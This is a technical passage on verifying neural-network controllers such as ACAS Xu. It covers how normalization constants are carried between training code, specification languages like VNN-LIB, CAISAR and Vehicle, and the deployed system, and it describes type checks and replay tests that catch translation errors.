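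*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) explains why existing provers are badly suited to the step from Ξ to Φ. Network verifiers can't reason about arbitrary computations in e and u. Interactive theorem provers, which check every step of a proof written by a person, can reason about them. But the person would have to write out Ξ by hand, which for an image means writing bounds on every pixel. By default, people write the specification three times, for the training program, the verifier and the theorem prover, and check informally that the versions agree.

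For ACAS Xu the mathematics is easy, and most of the difficulty is in keeping twelve constants identical in the training program, the specification and the deployed system. The constants are an offset and a divisor for each of the five inputs, and one offset and one divisor for the scores.

### Four ways to write property 3

The published versions of property 3 differ in how much of the translation the author does by hand:

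| Format | Shortest distance as written | Where the constants are | Who must get them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB | −0.30353 | not in the file | whoever converted the bounds |
| DNNV | 1,500 | two arrays in the property file | the author of the property |
| CAISAR, since 2024 | 1,500 | two functions in the specification | the author of the specification |
| Vehicle | 1,500 | a list of offsets, plus minima and maxima that give the divisors | the author of the specification |

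A VNN-LIB file usually contains only the translated numbers. It also states the opposite of the property, because a query can only check whether some input satisfies all the constraints. To prove that COC does not have the lowest score, the author has to assert that it does, and the property holds if the verifier returns UNSAT. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists this manual negation among the format's weaknesses.

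Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the current version on 14 December 2025. It still has no place for units, but its arithmetic lets an author keep the physical threshold visible. The lower limit on the distance could read:

```
(assert (>= (+ (* 60261.0 X[0,0]) 19791.091) 1500.0))
```

In ordinary notation, this is 60,261·z + 19,791.091 ≥ 1,500. A reader can check the 1,500 against the requirement and the other two numbers against the network's header.

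The declared number type affects this constraint. If the author declares 32-bit inputs, Roy and colleagues' semantics also apply 32-bit arithmetic to the constraint. Near 18,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.002 apart, so rounding could move the bound by a few thousandths of a foot. The type "real" avoids this, but it also explicitly permits the verifier to ignore the network's own floating-point rounding.

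Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query. An author could put the normalization in a small, separate ONNX file and require its outputs to equal the ACAS Xu network's inputs. The bounds would be in feet, and the deployed network file would stay unchanged. Under version 1.0, people had to merge two networks' files to link them. Roy and colleagues object that people then verified a different file from the one they deployed.

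A verifier may not support every feature of VNN-LIB 2.0. Conforming verifiers have a "supports" command that reports their capabilities, and VNN-LIB collects the results in a searchable database. For the 2026 competition, VNN-COMP asked benchmark proposers for ONNX networks, VNN-LIB specifications and a way to generate instances from a random seed, but its list doesn't include normalization constants.

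As of April 2024, DNNV's documentation puts the physical limits, offsets and divisors side by side in four short arrays, so a reader can check them all at a glance. But the constants belong to a single property file, so an author who wrote all ten properties this way would have to copy them ten times or load them from a shared file.

CAISAR switched from network units to physical units. Its earlier documentation gave property 1 in network units, with each bound written as an exact 64-bit number. A warning below the code stated that these values differed from those in the original property, which it described as having a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and an angle of −0.06 to 0.06 radians. Those limits belong to property 3. Property 1 requires a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet and allows any angle, so a reader could not have reproduced the code's lower bound of 0.6 from the warning.

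According to the warning, a future release would also let users specify the normalization. The specification that Alberti committed in April 2024 includes it. The file contains each constant twice, once for normalizing and once for the inverse, so anyone who corrects one copy must also correct the other. The distance offset, for example, is missing its decimals in both.

Vehicle's tutorial likewise states the limits in physical units, but its author has to supply the correct minima, maxima and offsets, and the wrong minimum for the ownship's speed gives a wrong divisor. Vehicle also lets an author declare a value as a parameter and supply it only when running the compiler. A script could therefore read the offsets and divisors from the .nnet header and pass them to Vehicle, so that the author doesn't have to copy them by hand.

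CAISAR sends the verifier a network file with the normalization added, whereas Vehicle sends the original network with a rewritten query. CAISAR supports more verifiers (nine, according to Alberti and colleagues), while Vehicle can pass its results to theorem provers. In all four examples, a person typed the constants rather than having a program read them from the network's file.

### What type checking catches

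A type checker runs before any verifier and rejects specifications that combine values that don't fit together. In Vehicle, a vector's type includes its length. In the tutorial, distance has index 0 in a vector of five inputs, and changing this index to 5 causes an error because the last valid index is 4. A list of four offsets would also fail. Daggitt and colleagues mention errors for input and output vectors that don't match the network's declared type.

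Vehicle's type checker does not catch missing or double scaling. The tutorial gives physical inputs the type UnnormalisedInput, but defines it as another name for Input, the type that the network accepts. Both are vectors of five real numbers. If an author writes "acasXu x" instead of "normAcasXu x", Vehicle accepts the specification and applies the network directly to values in feet and radians. It also accepts an input that has been normalized twice.

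Alberti's specification has the same weakness, since physical and network inputs share one type. CAISAR's language also can't include a vector's length in its type, so the specification checks the length with a separate premise.

A small example in the 2025 Vehicle paper shows how much damage a forgotten normalization can do. A network steers a car on a straight road in a crosswind. It receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position, x₀ and x₁, in metres from the centre of the road. Normalization maps −4 to 4 metres onto 0 to 1:

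z = (x + 4) / 8

If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output y must satisfy

−1.25 < y + 2x₀ − x₁ < 1.25

If the author forgets to normalize, the network inputs in the query run from −3.25 to 3.25, which includes every correctly normalized reading (0.09375 to 0.90625). Verifying too large a region would normally be the safer error, but here the readings also appear in the output condition, where they are now in the wrong units.

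When the current reading is 3.25 and the previous one is −3.25, the requirement calls for an output between −11 and −8.5. The network receives these readings as 0.90625 and 0.09375, and for those inputs the faulty specification requires an output between about −2.97 and −0.47. The two intervals do not overlap, so a proof that the network satisfies the faulty specification would guarantee that it violates the requirement.

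Distinct types would prevent this. In the notation of Haskell, the language in which Vehicle's developers wrote its compiler, the ACAS Xu types might look like this:

```
newtype Physical = Physical (Tensor Real [5])
newtype Scaled   = Scaled   (Tensor Real [5])

normalise : Physical -> Scaled
acasXu    : Scaled -> Output
```

Here "newtype" creates a type that the compiler keeps separate from every other, even if the contents look the same. Only normalise turns a Physical vector into a Scaled one, apart from explicit uses of the Scaled label. The compiler would then treat common mistakes as follows:

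| Mistake | Vehicle tutorial's types | Distinct types |
|---|---|---|
| Index outside the vector | rejected | rejected |
| Only four offsets | rejected | rejected |
| Unscaled input passed to the network | accepted | rejected |
| Input normalized twice | accepted | rejected |
| Divisor of 1,200 instead of 1,100 | accepted | accepted |
| Threshold entered in metres instead of feet | accepted | accepted |
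| The two speeds swapped | accepted | accepted |

A stricter design would give every component its own type, with separate types for feet, metres, radians and each aircraft's normalized speed. The compiler would then also reject a threshold labelled as metres, an offset in radians for a distance in feet, and the naive comparison z4 ≥ z5. It still could not detect a mix-up between divisors of 1,100 and 1,200 feet per second, because both have the same unit and meaning. The correct value can be checked only against the training program or the file it produced.

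The types in VNN-LIB 2.0 let a checker reject an out-of-range index or a sum of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, but not a speed that hasn't been normalized.

### A complete proof about a car

Once a verifier has proved the property of the steering network, Vehicle can export it to a theorem prover for use in a proof about the whole car. Vehicle originally supported only Agda. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They proved in all four systems that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

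The road in the 2025 version is 6 metres wide, so the car must stay within 3 metres of the centre. In each time step, the car's position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed, and the network's output y changes the velocity. Let p, p′ and p″ be three successive positions. Eliminating the velocity from the equations gives

p″ = 2p′ − p + y + (change in wind speed)

The network doesn't receive p′ and p but sensor readings of them, x₀ and x₁. Each reading is off by at most 0.25, so 2p′ − p differs from 2x₀ − x₁ by at most 0.75. The verified property limits y + 2x₀ − x₁ to less than 1.25 in either direction, and the wind adds at most 1:

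|p″| < 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3

The car is still on the road, so the next reading is within 3.25 metres of the centre and the property applies again. By induction, the result holds for any number of time steps. Many automated tools for such systems give guarantees only for a limited period.

The bound equals half the width of the road, so the argument leaves no margin for error. If the car's software rescaled the steering command by a factor missing from the specification, the verified limit of 1.25 would no longer apply to the car's actual change in velocity.

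The theorem prover can't detect such an error because it treats the network as a function with unknown contents and the verified property as an axiom or, in Isabelle/HOL, as an assumption. It checks the reasoning about wind and steering, but the user has to trust the verifier and Vehicle's translation. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge this and consider a mismatch between Vehicle and the theorem prover unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. They also suggest having the verifier produce a proof that the theorem prover can check. That would remove the need to trust the verifier, but it wouldn't catch a wrong normalization constant in the specification.

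In the example, the 2025 specification normalizes the readings, whereas the 2026 version applies the network directly to the sensor values. Each can be correct for its own network. But someone who used the 2026 specification with a network trained for the 2025 one would omit the normalization, as described above, and no tool would report a type error.

The 2026 paper also includes a medical case, in which a network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Using about 1,200 lines of Rocq, the team proved that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit under a simplified model of the body, provided that each dose reaches its peak before the next is given. The property treats the network's output as the dose. If the pump multiplied that output by a scale factor missing from the specification,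 the theorem wouldn't apply to the dose the patient received.

### From property 3 to a claim about flight

For ACAS Xu, the claim about the whole system is that the aircraft don't collide. In the closed-loop benchmark of Sheikhi and Bak, a state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no time remains until they lose vertical separation. A model of the aircraft's motion determines which states follow each advisory.

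Property 3 contributes almost nothing to this claim. The aircraft start so close together and approach so fast that they come within 500 feet of each other in at most about 0.67 seconds, before the system, which issues one advisory per second, can issue the next one. In that time, a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by 2 degrees and moves it about 12 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they reach the unsafe state whatever the network advises. A proof of safe flight would need properties that apply much earlier in the encounter.

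Such a proof can't succeed for the benchmark's most general case without further restrictions, because the claim is false there. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million simulations of each of eight test cases, with the intruder flying straight and the aircraft at the same altitude, and all eight cases produced collisions. The results column's heading gives the rates in per cent, but the caption describes them as collisions per million simulations. The most general case's rate of 0.0008 only makes sense as a percentage, equal to eight collisions, since a million simulations can't contain a fraction of a collision. In 2023 Sheikhi and Bak thought full verification of this case was beyond the available tools, and they proposed the smaller cases as intermediate goals.

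A proof about flight would also have to trust more of the translation than the constants, including the step that turns positions into a distance ρ and two angles. The published formula for the angle to the intruder is

θ = arctan((y_int − y_own) / (x_int − x_own + ρ)) − ψ_own

where ψ_own is the ownship's heading. The arctangent in this formula gives only half the intruder's direction, so a factor of 2 is missing in front of it. Suppose that the ownship is at the origin and flies along the y-axis, with the intruder 1,650 feet straight ahead. The correct angle is 0, but the formula gives π/4 − π/2 = −π/4, which would put the intruder 45 degrees to the right. The benchmark's code may well contain the correct formula, but anyone who implemented the printed one would get wrong inputs even with perfect normalization constants.

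The paper describes the next step as scaling each input to a range of −1 to 1, but with the networks' own constants, the inputs stay between −0.5 and 0.68. A programmer who scaled the inputs to fill the whole range from −1 to 1 would give the network 1 instead of 0.5 for an intruder at 1,200 feet per second.

Published descriptions of related systems contain unit errors too. Sasaki and colleagues give one advisory for VerticalCAS, the system for climbing and descending, as "Climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than the speed of sound. The intended unit is presumably feet per minute, so a property based on the printed unit would be wrong by a factor of 60.

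### Checking a translation

Five checks together catch most of these errors. CAISAR's earlier query for property 3 is a suitable example because it contains only normalized numbers.

The natural first step is to have a program copy the offsets and divisors from the header of the network's own .nnet file, since people mistype numbers or try to reconstruct them from the minima and maxima. If the verifier uses an ONNX version of the network, one should also run both versions on the same few inputs to confirm that the header belongs to the same network. This check misses cases where the deployed program uses constants that differ from those in the header, or where somebody folded the normalization into the weights and left the old header in place.

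The constants can then convert every threshold in the query back into physical units:

| Bound | Value in CAISAR's query | Converted back | Requirement | Covers the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | −0.3035311561 | 1,500.0000023 ft | 1,500 ft | no |
| Longest distance | −0.2985528119 | 1,800.0000021 ft | 1,800 ft | yes |
| Angle to intruder | ±0.0095492966 | ±0.0600000001 rad | ±0.06 rad | yes |
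| Lowest heading of intruder | 0.4933803236 | 3.1000000001 rad | 3.10 rad | no |
| Lowest speed of ownship | 0.3 | 980 ft/s | 980 ft/s | yes |
| Lowest speed of intruder | 0.3 | 960 ft/s | 960 ft/s | yes |

The translation is correct apart from rounding. Two lower bounds are slightly too high, so the query leaves out about two millionths of a foot and a ten-billionth of a radian. Changing them to −0.3035311562 and 0.4933803235 would close both gaps. Converting the requirement forwards as well shows whether the query omits a limit. Neither conversion can reveal a fault in the requirement itself. For example, property 3 omits head-on intruders with negative headings, but its limits of 3.10 and π convert back correctly.

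Both of these checks use only files, so the next one compares the translation with the deployed program. The program should log the five numbers that it passes to the network. Each input's map has two unknown constants, so two encounters are enough to check all ten, provided that every input differs between them:

| Input | First encounter | Expected network input | Second encounter | Expected network input |
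|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 ft | −0.30353 | 50,000 ft | 0.50130 |
| Angle to intruder | −0.06 rad | −0.00955 | 2 rad | 0.31831 |
| Heading of intruder | 3.10 rad | 0.49338 | −2 rad | −0.31831 |
| Speed of ownship | 980 ft/s | 0.3 | 200 ft/s | −0.40909 |
| Speed of intruder | 960 ft/s | 0.3 | 300 ft/s | −0.25 |

For example, if the program measured distance in metres, the first entry in its log would be −0.3208 instead of −0.3035. The program's final scores and advisory should also match those from a separate run of the network. This comparison tests the output conversion and the choice of the lowest score.

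At least one test should start from positions, because an encounter given as a distance and two angles skips the geometry calculations. A good choice is an intruder 1,650 feet straight ahead on the y-axis, flying directly towards the ownship. The angle to the intruder must be 0, which would expose the missing factor of 2. The test can also reveal a heading error. If the program represents the ownship's heading as π/2 and the intruder's as −π/2, subtracting the first from the second gives −π, which normalizes to −0.5. The query for property 3 covers normalized headings from 0.49338 to 0.5, so a proof wouldn't apply to an exactly head-on encounter unless the program converted −π to π.

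A comparison at a few points can miss special cases elsewhere. In the benchmark of Sheikhi and Bak, when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the system doesn't use the network and tells the ownship not to turn. Other programs might clip the distance instead. The test encounters should therefore include values at and beyond the end of each range, and angles on both sides of π.

Every counterexample from the verifier should also be run through the deployed program. This requires converting it into physical units with the constants from the file, checking it against each line of the premise, and constructing positions that produce the encounter. For example, the suspected violation near the Vehicle tutorial's counterexample has a distance of 1,799.99 feet, an angle of 0.05695 radians, a heading just above 3.10 radians, and speeds of 980 and 960 feet per second. If the ownship flies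 along the y-axis from the origin, the intruder starts about 1,797 feet ahead and 102 feet to the left. The logged network inputs should match the verifier's, apart from rounding. If they do and the program advises COC, the violation is real.

A successful proof produces no counterexample to replay. One can still replay the input from a test for vacuous properties, but a better option is to run the corners of the intended region with the lowest and highest values through the deployed preprocessing and check that both results lie within the query's bounds. If the preprocessing rescales each input separately with a positive divisor, passing this check shows that the whole region lies within the bounds. It doesn't show this if the preprocessing clips, wraps or mixes inputs. In exact arithmetic, CAISAR's query would fail the check at the lowest corner because two of its bounds are rounded.

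Finally, the team should store the constants with the proof, along with the requirement in physical units, the query, the verifier's version and settings, and the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB. Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes omit those last two. Vehicle already automates part of this by storing the verification result, any parameter values and a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes when the file does. Its interfaces to Agda and Rocq use the hash to detect a changed network, but those to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra don't yet.

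A hash of the network file stays the same when someone changes the divisor in the surrounding program, so the stored record should also include a hash of the preprocessing code and its settings. The deployed system can also compare its constants with the record each time it starts. This protects against later changes, but if the constants were already wrong when the team ran the verifier, the record will contain the same error.
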